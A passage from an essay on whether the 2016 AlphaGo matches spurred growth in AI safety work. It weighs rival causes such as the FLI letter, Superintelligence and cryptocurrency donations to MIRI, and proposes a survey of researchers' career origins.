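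But other possible causes had delayed effects too. FLI published its open letter in January 2015, and CHAI launched just over eighteen months later. *Superintelligence* came out in mid-2014, and a reader who took two or three years to start an organization would have done so in 2016 or 2017. New money also affected the field in 2017, when people who had become rich through cryptocurrency donated to MIRI, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

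A founding would count as a delayed effect of the matches only if its founders first planned it after the relevant match and evidence from the time showed that the match prompted them. DeepMind Ethics & Society comes closest on timing but has no stated connection to the matches. An email from March or April 2016 proposing the unit because of the Seoul match would make it the best case for an AlphaGo effect.

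Any AlphaGo effect would probably take longest to appear through people's careers. A student who watched the Lee Sedol match, decided to work on AI safety and began a doctorate that autumn would probably have finished in 2020 or 2021. Neither the spending estimates nor the foundings up to 2018 would show much of that student's work. A survey could look for such people by asking safety researchers what first drew them to the subject and in which year, preferably without mentioning AlphaGo.
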